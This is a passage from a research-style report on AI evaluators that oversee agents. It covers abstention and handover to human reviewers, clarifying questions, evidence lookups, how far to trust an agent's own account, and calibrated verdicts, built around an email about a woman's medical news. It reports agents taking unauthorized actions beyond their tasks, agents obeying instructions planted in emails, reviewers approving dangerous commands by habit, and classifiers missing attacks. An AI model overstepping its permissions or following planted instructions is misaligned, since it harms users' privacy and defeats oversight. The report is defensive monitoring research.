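| The record does not show who Daniel is | The woman, or someone she has chosen who knows them both |
| The evaluator does not know what is customary in her family or workplace | Someone who belongs to it |
| The record is complete, but the case is difficult to reason about | A stronger model or a careful reviewer |
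| People who know all the facts disagree | Whoever is responsible for the policy |

Escalating to a stronger model therefore makes sense only in the third row. A stronger model may guess better about Daniel, and perhaps more confidently, but it would be guessing from the same first name.

The woman is usually the best reviewer when the news is her own. She is a worse choice if she asks the agent to pass on a colleague's diagnosis. She may know all the facts, but she has an interest in the answer, and she cannot waive the colleague's privacy. An independent reviewer would have to decide, possibly after getting the facts from her.

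Handing over a case also passes on private information. If the builder sends the full email to a hired reviewer to decide whether the woman's manager may learn why she is going to hospital, the reviewer, a stranger, learns the reason too. Often the reviewer needs only a note that the message gives the medical reason for an absence.

### What to send with it

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) points out that people who work with an algorithm often do not know what information it lacked. A reviewer who is told only "please check this message" may assume that the evaluator has already looked Daniel up.

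Software often makes this worse by showing the reviewer the wrong information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Prompts typically displayed a command but not its effect on the files.

For the email, the handover should show the woman the message, the open question and what follows from each answer. It could read: "This tells Daniel why you are going to hospital. Your records do not show who he is. Send it all, send only the date, or send nothing?" It should also say how long the message can wait. For other actions, it should say whether they can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends including this in permission prompts.

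*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's platform for agents distinguishes between asking a user to confirm an action and returning control to a person who can change the action or add context. A case with a missing fact needs to go back to a person in this second way, because a plain yes or no would not supply the fact.

An evaluator that hands a case on should probably leave out its own guess. In the experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the model had deferred. Showing the model's answer made them less accurate overall. On photographs the model had got wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9% when people saw only its answer, compared with 50.6% under the other conditions.

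Simply telling people that a model has abstained can also mislead them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and a model predicted each condition separately. When it withheld a prediction, the clinicians read that "the model defers to you". They then failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI, even though each had confirmed beforehand that the model was not giving an opinion when it withheld a prediction.

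Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. They also think their results may differ from the wildlife study's because clinicians saw some predictions but not others. An evaluator creates a similar situation if it approves the date of an appointment but abstains on the reason. The reviewer could assume that the reason is fine too, so the handover should say that nobody has approved it.

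### Reviewers who approve by habit

Abstention fails quickly if it sends people more cases than they can review. An evaluator with 60% coverage that reads 10,000 messages a day leaves 4,000 for people. At 30 seconds each, that is about 33 hours of work a day. The signs of overload are a growing queue, longer waits, and messages that go out because nobody answered in time.

Reviewers who keep up by no longer reading the cases are harder to notice. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that doctors override more than 90% of medication alerts in some settings, and that this can become automatic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users wrote rules for what an agent could do and when it had to ask. The agent still carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had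 personally approved 133 of them.

A reviewer who clears every case without reading it is worse than no reviewer. With the invented costs from the previous section, the review costs 1.5 and the mistakes cost 3.0, for a total of 4.5, whereas condemning the message without review costs 2.8. If the reviewer clears only a share h of cases unread and judges the rest correctly, the total is 1.5 + 3h, and review remains the better choice as long as h is below about 43%.

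A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers have stopped reading. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes this point about overridden alerts, many of which were not worth heeding, and recommends also monitoring response times and the reasons people give. A builder who knows that 70% of the deferred emails are acceptable should expect an approval rate of around 70% and worry if it reaches 98%. The most direct check is to slip in cases with known answers and see whether reviewers catch the bad ones.

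Even conscientious reviewers get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study in which the share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The remedies in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) include moving people between tasks and flagging low-quality approvals. Sending reviewers fewer of the cases they cannot settle would also help.

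### Unequal abstention

Raising the threshold usually improves average accuracy, but some groups may gain much less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. On one dataset, when the model answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On another, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

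This happened because the model was often confidently wrong about the worst group. In one dataset of chest X-rays, most patients with fluid around the lungs already had a chest tube or another device, and a model can learn to look for the device. It then misses untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Raising the threshold does not remove these mistakes when the model makes them confidently. An evaluator could similarly learn that telling relatives about an illness is fine, because it is fine in most families, and confidently approve messages that do so in families where it is not.

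Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate for all of them. This training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. A builder may not know users' customs, and may have good reasons not to collect that information.

An evaluator can also abstain too often on some people. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had language models infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. An older tool that labelled everyone was correct for 90.0% of the same voters, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from skipping the difficult names. It disproportionately skipped older Black voters. Partly for this reason, its labels overstated the 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years.

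A builder can misjudge how often an agent misbehaves by using only the cases the evaluator decided. If the evaluator abstains mostly on messages within immigrant families, the estimate provides little information about how the agent treats those families.

Two studies suggest that an evaluator may abstain too little on people whose customs it does not know, though neither measured abstention. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that four leading models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. When the prompt named no society, their answers most resembled those for the United States. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) found that models matched local moral preferences well in about 31% of English and Spanish tests, but only 17% to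 19% of Japanese and Chinese ones. The models often gave the same answer every time, so a confidence score based on repeated runs would have been high.

The builder therefore has to compare groups on both coverage and error. Setting the same error limit for every group is not enough, because groups whose cases are harder for the model will get fewer answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method. If coverage is 80% for one community and 30% for another, most messages from the second have to wait for a reviewer, and strangers may read far more of that community's mail. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar two-track system in lending, where under-represented applicants are more likely to end up with an unaided human decision.

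Coverage is easy to count from the evaluator's logs if crashes and unreadable outputs have their own category. Measuring error takes more work because the cases that the evaluator decided confidently never reach a reviewer, so people who know each community's customs have to label a sample of them.

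## Asking for the missing fact

An evaluator that asks about Daniel has to choose what to ask and whom, then decide how much of the answer to believe. The woman can quickly say who Daniel is, but only the agent can explain why it wrote to him. Training may have taught the agent to give whatever answer gets a good verdict.

### Choosing the question

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of choosing a question by how much its answers would change a moral verdict. The system builds on Delphi, a model that takes a short description of an action and outputs the probabilities that the action is bad, OK or good. Offering someone a cup of coffee is normally fine, but not if that person is a toddler, so "Who did you offer it to?" is worth asking. The answer to "When did you offer it?" usually wouldn't change the verdict.

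During training, one model writes a question about a situation. A second model invents two answers, one that strengthens the default judgment and one that weakens it. A filter discards answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it. A third model merges each remaining answer with the situation into a single sentence, such as "offering coffee to a toddler", and Delphi judges both sentences. The reward for the question is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two verdicts:

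r = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s) = H(M) − ½[H(P_w) + H(P_s)], where M = ½(P_w + P_s)

P_w and P_s are Delphi's probabilities after the weakening and the strengthening answer, and M is their average. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the two verdicts are identical and 1 when they are certain and opposite. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to generate questions with higher rewards. After training, the model takes only the situation as input, and a real person answers its question.

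The table applies the formula to the email, with invented probabilities and only two verdicts, "acceptable" and "wrong".

| Question | Strengthening answer | Weakening answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Daniel? | Her husband: 90% acceptable | Her manager: 10% acceptable | 0.53 |
| When was it sent? | Tuesday afternoon: 90% acceptable | Three in the morning: 85% acceptable | 0.004 |
| Is Daniel blackmailing her? | No: 90% acceptable | Yes: 0% acceptable | 0.76 |

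For "Who is Daniel?", the two verdicts average 50% acceptable, which has an entropy of 1. Each verdict alone has an entropy of 0.47, so the divergence is 0.53, more than a hundred times the divergence for the time of sending.

The formula ignores how likely each answer is. In the third row, the blackmail question therefore gets the highest reward, although its answer is almost always no. A builder can correct this by weighting the two verdicts by the probabilities of their answers, both in the average M and in the entropies subtracted from it. If 70% of such Daniels are husbands and 30% are managers, "Who is Daniel?" scores 0.46. If one in a thousand is a blackmailer, the blackmail question scores 0.003. The evaluator should still compare the value of the answer with the burden of asking.

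To start training the question model, Pyatkin and colleagues collected questions from crowd workers, who imagined that a colleague had come to them for advice. Five workers wrote a question for each of 6,425 situations. More than one worker wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations. The instructions discouraged yes-or-no questions because these can lead the person answering. "Is Daniel your husband?" is leading because it suggests the answer that would let the message through.

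Pyatkin and colleagues then had people assess the system's questions on 500 new situations. The assessors judged each situation, then said whether they could think of one answer to the question that would support their judgment and another that would reverse it. They could think of both for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, after the researchers removed irrelevant and uninformative ones. The figure was 37% for a simpler system that always asked "why", and 34% for the question model before reinforcement learning.

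Another system in the comparison wrote questions with 14 different opening words and picked the one with the greatest divergence. It changed Delphi's verdict more often than ClarifyDelphi did (for 33% of answers, compared with 25%), but assessors could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. Selecting strongly for divergence apparently found questions that affected Delphi's judgments more than people's. In addition, most of the workers behind both Delphi and the new questions were in the United States. A builder who uses this method should therefore use it to choose among questions that paired labelling has already shown to matter, rather than to generate new ones.

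### How well models know what to ask

Models are fairly good at recognising that something is missing when asked directly, but much worse at working out what it is. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most problems, the researchers knew exactly which facts would settle the answer and could vary how many were missing. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer the newest.

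On the logic problems, the models almost never said that nothing was missing (0.6% of cases). But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked the right two facts in more than 40% of problems, or the right three in more than 20%. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little, and in full conversations they often stopped asking too soon.

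An evaluator with this habit might learn that Daniel is the manager and condemn the message without asking whether the woman had told the agent to inform him. It should withhold its verdict until every question on the list has an answer or the remaining answers could no longer affect it.

On logic problems that needed at least two facts, a poor first question did little harm if the model kept going. Conversations where only the second question uncovered a needed fact ended with enough information almost as often as those where the first question did, and the gap was within five percentage points for 12 of 14 models. Order mattered more in medical cases, where one finding determines which test is relevant next. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers even when they eventually got every fact.

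Spreading a fixed number of questions over several turns often worked better than asking them all at once. But Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, and a woman who gets five separate messages about one email may find them more annoying than one message with five questions.

A test on court cases comes closer to an evaluator's job. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 432 Chinese civil judgments. For each, a model wrote two consultations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one missing facts that the court's decision depended on. Two legal experts checked and corrected them. The researchers told ten models to ask for the missing details and gave them two attempts. Even the best, Claude Opus 5, asked no relevant and answerable question in about 26% of the incomplete cases. When models could ask questions before predicting the court's verdict,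 their predictions were still 23.84% worse on average than with the complete consultation. The "client" was a language model that had been given the key facts, so real clients would probably be harder to question.

Agents can also fail to ask what a user intends. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 2,208 versions of 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository. The agents asked more often as the target became less clear, for instance when "the old one" could refer to several things. They did not ask consistently more when it was unclear what the user wanted done, and the size of the possible damage made little difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague purpose, unlike an unclear target, gives the agent nothing specific to ask about.

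How often a model asked also depended on the software around it. One model asked in 31.8% of runs inside its own maker's program but in only 10.5% inside another, possibly because the first made asking easier. A developer should therefore write the questions about intention in advance, such as "Did you want Daniel to know the reason?", and give the evaluator a dedicated way to send them.

### Whom to ask

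The woman is usually the best source on who Daniel is and what she wanted, but she may not volunteer the fact that matters. In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 16 students read a court case for two minutes and then described it from memory, as if they were the plaintiff seeking advice. The law students included 86.6% of the facts central to the dispute, while the other students included 68.1% in accounts that were almost as long. People who do not know what a verdict depends on can leave it out without meaning to hide anything, so a specific question is better than "Is there anything else I should know?"

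It also helps to ask for a fact instead of permission, because users can't answer a question like "Who is Daniel?" by clicking "yes" out of habit. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, Anthropic was making a case for its automatic classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects.

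If the news is a colleague's diagnosis, only the colleague can say whether they agreed to share it. Daniel is a poor source, because asking him whether he is her husband reveals that there is private news about her, and a curious manager could lie. Complaints from affected people are useful later, but their absence proves little, because people can't object to a disclosure they never hear about.

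The agent is the quickest source for the missing fact and has often read the relevant mail, but its conduct is under review. The evaluator can often look for the fact on its own before relying on the agent's answer.

### Looking it up

What an evaluator sees can matter more than which model is used. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges with and without the source material on LLM-AggreFact, a fact-checking benchmark. The worst judge with the source material had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without it and 0.5 for guessing.

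An evaluator that gathers evidence before it decides is an example of what You and colleagues call "Agent-as-a-Judge". They describe the process in four steps:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t),  o_t = Ω(a_t),  s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t),  ŷ = g(s_T)

Here s_t is what the evaluator has gathered so far, starting with the record. A policy π chooses the next check, a_t, which returns a result, o_t. The update u adds o_t to s_t, and after the last check, g turns everything gathered into a verdict. The policy can be a fixed list of checks, or it can choose each check based on the last result.

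You et al. distinguish several ways of deciding when to use a tool, and most of them would suit the email. The evaluator could follow a fixed rule and open the recipient's contact card whenever a message contains medical details. It could instead search only if the record doesn't show who Daniel is. It could also let one result guide the next search. For example, if a three-year-old card says "husband", it could check recent mail for signs of a divorce.

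You et al. compared five such evaluators on three benchmarks and found no consistent advantage, but those benchmarks mainly test whether a judge prefers the better answer, not whether it finds missing evidence. They also warn about memory, because tests of one early system suggested that stored findings helped little and could carry errors forward. An evaluator that once recorded Daniel as the husband might keep approving messages to him after the divorce.

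The clearest evidence in favor of seeking the missing fact comes from commands, whose effects the evaluator can observe. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the evaluator a short report of the effects. If the evaluator blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. The researchers tested it on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and command. In the dangerous version, the program that the command started also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone.

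Only the observed effects let the evaluator tell the twins apart. Without the report of those effects, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them, and it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. When the same model instead read the files and predicted the effects, the prediction prevented about as much harm as observation did, but the evaluator still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Showing the evaluator more of the conversation, without evidence of the effects, reduced harm but increased needless blocks.

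Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot undo effects outside the isolated workspace, and a sent email is one such effect. A trial run also wouldn't show who Daniel is. Small, targeted lookups suit this case better. Before a command that might discard a user's changes, Anthropic's classifier now gets information about which changes are not yet saved to the repository's history. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier gets information about whether the destination is public or private. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding context of this kind, the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

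Lookups can still mislead. Badshah and colleagues found that web searches corrected some confident mistakes, such as a judge's claim that the flag of Chad is a plain green rectangle. But they also describe three ways a lookup can fail: the search returns something irrelevant, it returns too little, or the judge misreads good evidence. In the inbox, these could be a card for a different Daniel, a card with only a phone number, and an old card that the evaluator takes to be current.

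A search also exposes the evaluator to private mail and to text that an attacker may have planted. Caper reduces the second risk with a short structured report, though planted text could still get into it. The report has a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full log. For the email, a small program could return only the relationship on Daniel's card and the date somebody last changed it.

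### How far to believe the agent

The agent's own account is informative because the agent's actions may not show which of several readings of the request it chose. But the account may leave out what would count against the agent, and it reflects only what the agent read and how it understood it. For example, an honest agent that trusted an old contact card will report that Daniel is the husband. Some classifiers never receive such explanations.

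An evaluator that sees the explanation should break it into separate claims. The agent might reply that it wrote to Daniel because he is her husband, he had offered to drive her, and she had asked it to keep him informed.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Daniel is her husband | The contact card, its date and recent mail |
| He offered to drive her | His message in the inbox |
| She asked the agent to keep him informed | An exact quotation, which software matches against her messages |
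| These were the agent's reasons | Nothing in the record can settle this |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, tested what a reviewer gains from such an account. They used tasks from AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built to test Claude Code's automatic classifier. The requests are clear about what the user wants done but ambiguous about, for example, which objects the agent may change. An early version of the classifier missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it did not review file edits, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something.

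Wang and colleagues had a strong model plan how to carry out 96 of these requests and a smaller model approve or refuse each command. One reviewer saw only the user's words and the command, while another also saw the planner's stated goal and a quotation from the user that software had checked.

| Result (runs out of 96) | Command only | Goal and checked quotation as well |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action | 10 | 2 |
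| Authorized work left unfinished | 76 | 87 |
| Everything finished, nothing unauthorized | 10 | 7 |

Much of the fall from ten to two came from the agent doing less. It made changes in only nine runs with the stated goal, compared with 20 without it. Many runs also stopped because the requests used a term that appeared nowhere in the simulated environment. When the researchers explained the term, the agent made unauthorized changes in 18 runs with the stated goal and 25 without it, a difference that chance could explain. It also finished the work safely in clearly fewer runs when the reviewer saw the goal, 19 against 32.

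The remaining errors all involved the wrong target and came from requests such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx", where the planner had to work out which jobs the user meant. It could quote the user accurately and name the jobs precisely, yet still choose somebody else's. No reviewer could see the environment, so none could check whose jobs they were. Daniel's case has the same problem, because a genuine quotation of "keep on top of the inbox" does not show that he is her husband or that she wanted him to know.

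The quotation check itself worked well. In a separate test, the researchers slipped an extra request into the planner's copy of the user's message, and the software rejected every quotation of the added words. Having the model state a goal that nobody reads was less useful. When the strong model worked alone and had to declare its intention before each change, it took unauthorized actions in 10 runs, compared with 15 without the rule. That difference could also be chance, and fewer than half of the runs that changed something contained a declaration.

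In the arrangement that gives *Intent Contracts* its name, the planner has no tools. It describes a step, and the smaller model writes the command. On the original requests, this produced as many unauthorized actions as the reviewer that saw only commands, ten in 96, but it could carry out part of a request. When the planner added work that the user had not asked for, this arrangement still finished the real task in 27 of 30 runs. The reviewer that saw the goal finished it in only 16, because it could only approve or refuse a whole command. An evaluator of emails could likewise let the date through and hold back the reason.

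Wang and colleagues also told the smaller model to decline whenever it could not tell that the user had asked for a change. Unauthorized actions still occurred in 30 runs, compared with 29 without this instruction. The model apparently saw no reason to doubt a request with a precise goal and a genuine quotation. All these results come from one pair of cooperative models, so they are weak evidence about how an agent that sets out to deceive would behave.

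### Estimating intention

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a system can only estimate what a user intended. Software can check that a payment is under a limit before making it and confirm this afterwards, but it can't confirm what the user intended, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind. Feedback is a poor substitute, since it measures what users will tolerate, and people judge a decision more kindly when it turns out well. The woman, for example, may say she was happy for Daniel to know because he then drove her to the hospital.

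Bhatia and Neuman object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a payment standard from Mastercard and Google, because the standard can prove that a user authorized a certain amount, merchant and time window, but not that the purchase was what the user wanted. They recommend reporting two results: a pass or fail on whether the action followed the rules, and a separate estimate of whether it matched the user's intention, with the uncertainty stated. They would require more confidence for actions that are harder to undo.

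The recommendation is sound, but the argument for it proves less than it may seem to. People can't be certain of many ordinary facts either, such as whether a contact card is current, but they still check them well enough to act on. Some apparent doubts about intention are really doubts about such facts. In the *Intent Contracts* experiments, the user wanted the agent to deal with the user's own jobs, and the agent could have checked the environment to see which jobs those were. If the woman wrote "tell Daniel why I'm away", the instruction is in her messages, and the remaining doubt is mostly about whether she meant it or later changed her mind.

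A developer could also test the evaluator's estimates of intention by asking a sample of users what they want before the agent acts, hiding the answers from the evaluator, and checking whether its 80% estimates are right about 80% of the time. The outcome then can't influence the users' answers, although they may still misreport what they want.

Bhatia and Neuman have a stronger case when the user had no view. The woman may never have considered whether "keep work posted" included the reasons for her absences. If so, she had no earlier intention to discover, and asking her makes her form one. Her answer can authorize the next message but is weak evidence about whether she authorized the last one.

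A developer can test the agent's reasons in a way that would be impossible with a person. If the evaluator suspects that the agent obeyed an instruction planted in a stranger's email, the developer can remove that email from a copy of the inbox and run the agent again several times. If the agent stops writing to Daniel, the planted instruction was probably the cause, whatever the agent said about its motives. If it writes to him just as often, the instruction probably made little difference. The test needs a faithful copy of the inbox and a safe place to run the agent, so it suits an investigation or a sample of training cases better than an email that is waiting to go out.

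## Hedging with probabilities and conditional verdicts

An evaluator that cannot find out who Daniel is can report its doubt instead of giving a plain verdict. It can do this in three main ways.

| Hedge | For the email to Daniel | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "30% likely to be wrong" | Why the evaluator is unsure |
| Range | "Between 10% and 60% likely to be wrong" | Why it is unsure, and which part of the range is most likely |
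| Conditional verdict | "Acceptable if he is her husband, wrong if he is her manager" | How likely each case is |

A probability is the easiest to score. A conditional verdict is usually more useful to someone who can look up the missing fact.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule assigns a numerical score to a forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, (r − y)², where r is the reported probability that the message was wrong, and y is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was acceptable. Lower scores are better.

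Suppose the true chance is 0.3.

| Report | Loss if wrong (30%) | Loss if acceptable (70%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For any true chance p, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when r equals p. (Gneiting and Raftery's version adds up the error on both outcomes, which doubles every figure but leaves the best report the same.)

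Under some reasonable-looking scoring rules, reporting the true probability does not minimize the average loss. If the loss were the distance between the reported probability r and the outcome y (0 or 1), and the true probability were 0.3, the average loss would be 0.42 for reporting 0.3 and 0.30 for reporting 0. An evaluator trained on that rule would therefore learn to sound certain.

The Brier score also penalizes an evaluator that gives every message a 30% chance of being wrong. If 30% of the messages are wrong, this evaluator is well calibrated, but its average penalty is 0.21. A second evaluator finds the contact card for half of the messages, judges those correctly with certainty, and gives 30% for the rest. It is also well calibrated, but its average penalty is only 0.105 because it has more information.

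Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, used the Brier score as a training reward. Their judge compares two answers to a prompt and states the probability that people would prefer the second. When the researchers simply asked one model for its confidence, the mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.1255. Training cut this to 0.0764. Rescaling the model's internal scores by a single number learned from labelled cases takes much less computation and gave an error of 0.0839. The labels came from another language model playing various personas, so the experiment does not show how well the method would match real people.

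The labels have to come from people who know who Daniel is, as with the guarantees for abstaining. Otherwise the best report is only the share of uninformed people who object.

### Ranges

Ranges work best for quantities that somebody can later observe, such as a rating. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts guaranteed ranges around language models' ratings of texts, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. In the simplest version, the builder measures how far the model's rating was from the human one on each of 99 labelled examples and takes the 90th smallest difference as the margin. A new rating plus or minus that margin will contain the human rating at least 90% of the time, as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones.

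The guarantee does not ensure that the range is narrow enough to be useful. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one method gave ranges 1.15 points wide for the consistency of summaries, but 3.82 points wide for one set of reasoning problems, on a 4-point-wide scale. Another method narrowed the ranges for the reasoning problems to 1.86 points, but they contained the human rating only 69% of the time.

Scoring Daniel's email at the midpoint of the range would be a mistake, although Sheng and colleagues suggest the midpoint as a better single score than the model's own rating. If people who know the facts rate the message 1 for a husband and 5 for a manager, the midpoint is 3, which is wrong for both men.

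A deeper problem with a range around a probability is that there may be no way to train an evaluator to report it honestly. Proper scoring rules reward a model for reporting an honest probability, but Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that there seems to be no loss function that similarly rewards it for honestly reporting how unsure it is of that probability. In the email example, if the evaluator says "between 10% and 60%" and Daniel turns out to be the manager, that neither confirms nor refutes the range. A builder can still use such a range to warn that few similar cases have been reviewed, but should probably calculate it from the number of reviews rather than train the evaluator to state it.

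### Two meanings of 0.5

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) points out that when a model predicts moral judgments, 0.5 can mean either a 50% chance that everyone picks a verdict or certainty that half of people do. An evaluator may report 0.5 because it has no information about who Daniel is, or because it is given that he is her manager and predicts that half of all people will object.

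Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, show how to separate the two. Let z be a possible answer to the missing question, p_z the share of informed people who would call the message wrong given that answer, and p the average of p_z over the possible answers. If y is the verdict of one such person picked at random, the expected Brier loss has three parts:

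E_z[p_z(1 − p_z)] + E_z[(p_z − p)²] + (p − r)²

The first part is the disagreement that remains when everyone knows the fact. The second is how much better the evaluator would do if it knew the fact, and the third is the evaluator's own error. These correspond closely to the three sources of doubt from the start of the report: values, missing facts and bad reasoning.

The table assumes that the evaluator reports p exactly, so it leaves out the third part. The last row uses the invented results from the paired-labelling example, with 70% husbands and 30% managers.

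| Case | p | Expected loss | Saved by learning the fact | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of such Daniels are managers, and everyone agrees once they know | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Daniel is known to be the manager, and half of people object | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% object if he is her husband, 80% if he is her manager | 0.31 | 0.214 | 0.103 | 0.111 |

The evaluator should ask in the first case but has nothing to ask about in the second. In the third, asking would remove about half of the expected loss.

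Estimating these parts for a real model is harder. Vashurin and colleagues tried it using clarified versions of factual questions, much as the completion test fills a gap in several ways. They checked how often the second part was higher for an incomplete question than for a complete one, where guessing would give 50%. It was higher 77% to 79% of the time for deliberately damaged questions, but ordinary measures of uncertainty did nearly as well. For naturally ambiguous questions, it was higher 60% to 67% of the time, while the ordinary measures did no better than guessing. This is some progress, but the method is not reliable enough for a case like a woman's medical news.

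The earlier paper *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) also compares a model's answers across clarifications, but it mostly attributes the remaining uncertainty to the model's lack of knowledge. Vashurin and colleagues object that an outcome can stay uncertain even for a perfect model. This is clearly true in moral cases, since people who know everything about Daniel may still disagree.

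Lourie and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how many people would choose each verdict. It outputs a positive number for each verdict. The ratio between the numbers gives the expected split, and their total shows how certain that split is. With two verdicts, outputs of 50 and 50 mean that people will split almost evenly. Outputs of 0.05 and 0.05 give the same expected split, but mean that nearly everyone will probably choose the same verdict, though the outputs don't indicate which.

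The method needs several labels per case, because with only one the loss depends on the ratio alone and the model can't learn the total. This complicates the advice from Li and colleagues, who found that 50,000 prompts with one label each trained a better judge than 5,000 prompts with ten. They also used different training methods for the two sets, which may explain some of the difference. A builder who wants to know what a 0.5 means still needs several labels per case, even if one is enough to get a good average probability.

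### Keeping the labels or settling on one

One reason to give a probability instead of a plain verdict is the evidence that people's disagreement is real. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 people per item how likely one sentence was to be true given another. Removing unreliable raters left 496 items with an average of 39 labels each. They then tested whether one cluster of answers or several better predicted held-out labels. For 20% of the items, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. For example, some people think that to swat something is to hit it forcefully and others do not, so averaging their answers produces a view that hardly anyone holds.

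Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, named this phenomenon "human label variation", avoiding "disagreement" because that word implies that only one side can be right. She accepts a single label for questions like whether a picture contains a bird, but otherwise asks researchers to release each annotator's label and test models against the whole distribution of labels. She also admits that the problem of telling real variation from error is unsolved.

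Models do not reproduce this variation by default. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared ten models' verdicts with 51,776 human judgments of 1,618 dilemmas from the AmITheAsshole forum. The models' verdicts were close to the human ones when people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by 34 percentage points on average, because the models often gave the same verdict every time. An evaluator that gets its probability by running a model repeatedly and counting verdicts would therefore look most overconfident on the most divisive cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found the same pattern in organ allocation decisions. Training on a few human decisions made models express more indecision, but not reliably in the cases where people were undecided.

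There is also a good case against treating a split in judgments as the truth. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), annotators disagreed because some had trouble imagining a different scenario, and typically only one label was correct. Similarly, if 80% of people who know nothing about Daniel pass the message, the other 20% may be the ones who thought of a manager. Recording the 80–20 split as the truth about the email would then preserve the majority's failure to consider that possibility.

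More context does not always produce agreement either. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters a whole paragraph instead of a sentence, the variance of their answers rose from 0.41 to 0.56. They call this result preliminary, because longer texts are also more tiring to judge. The paragraphs were just the surrounding text, not context chosen to settle the question, so the result is stronger evidence against giving labellers the entire inbox than against telling them who Daniel is.

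The sensible order is to supply the decisive fact first and keep the spread of labels that remains.

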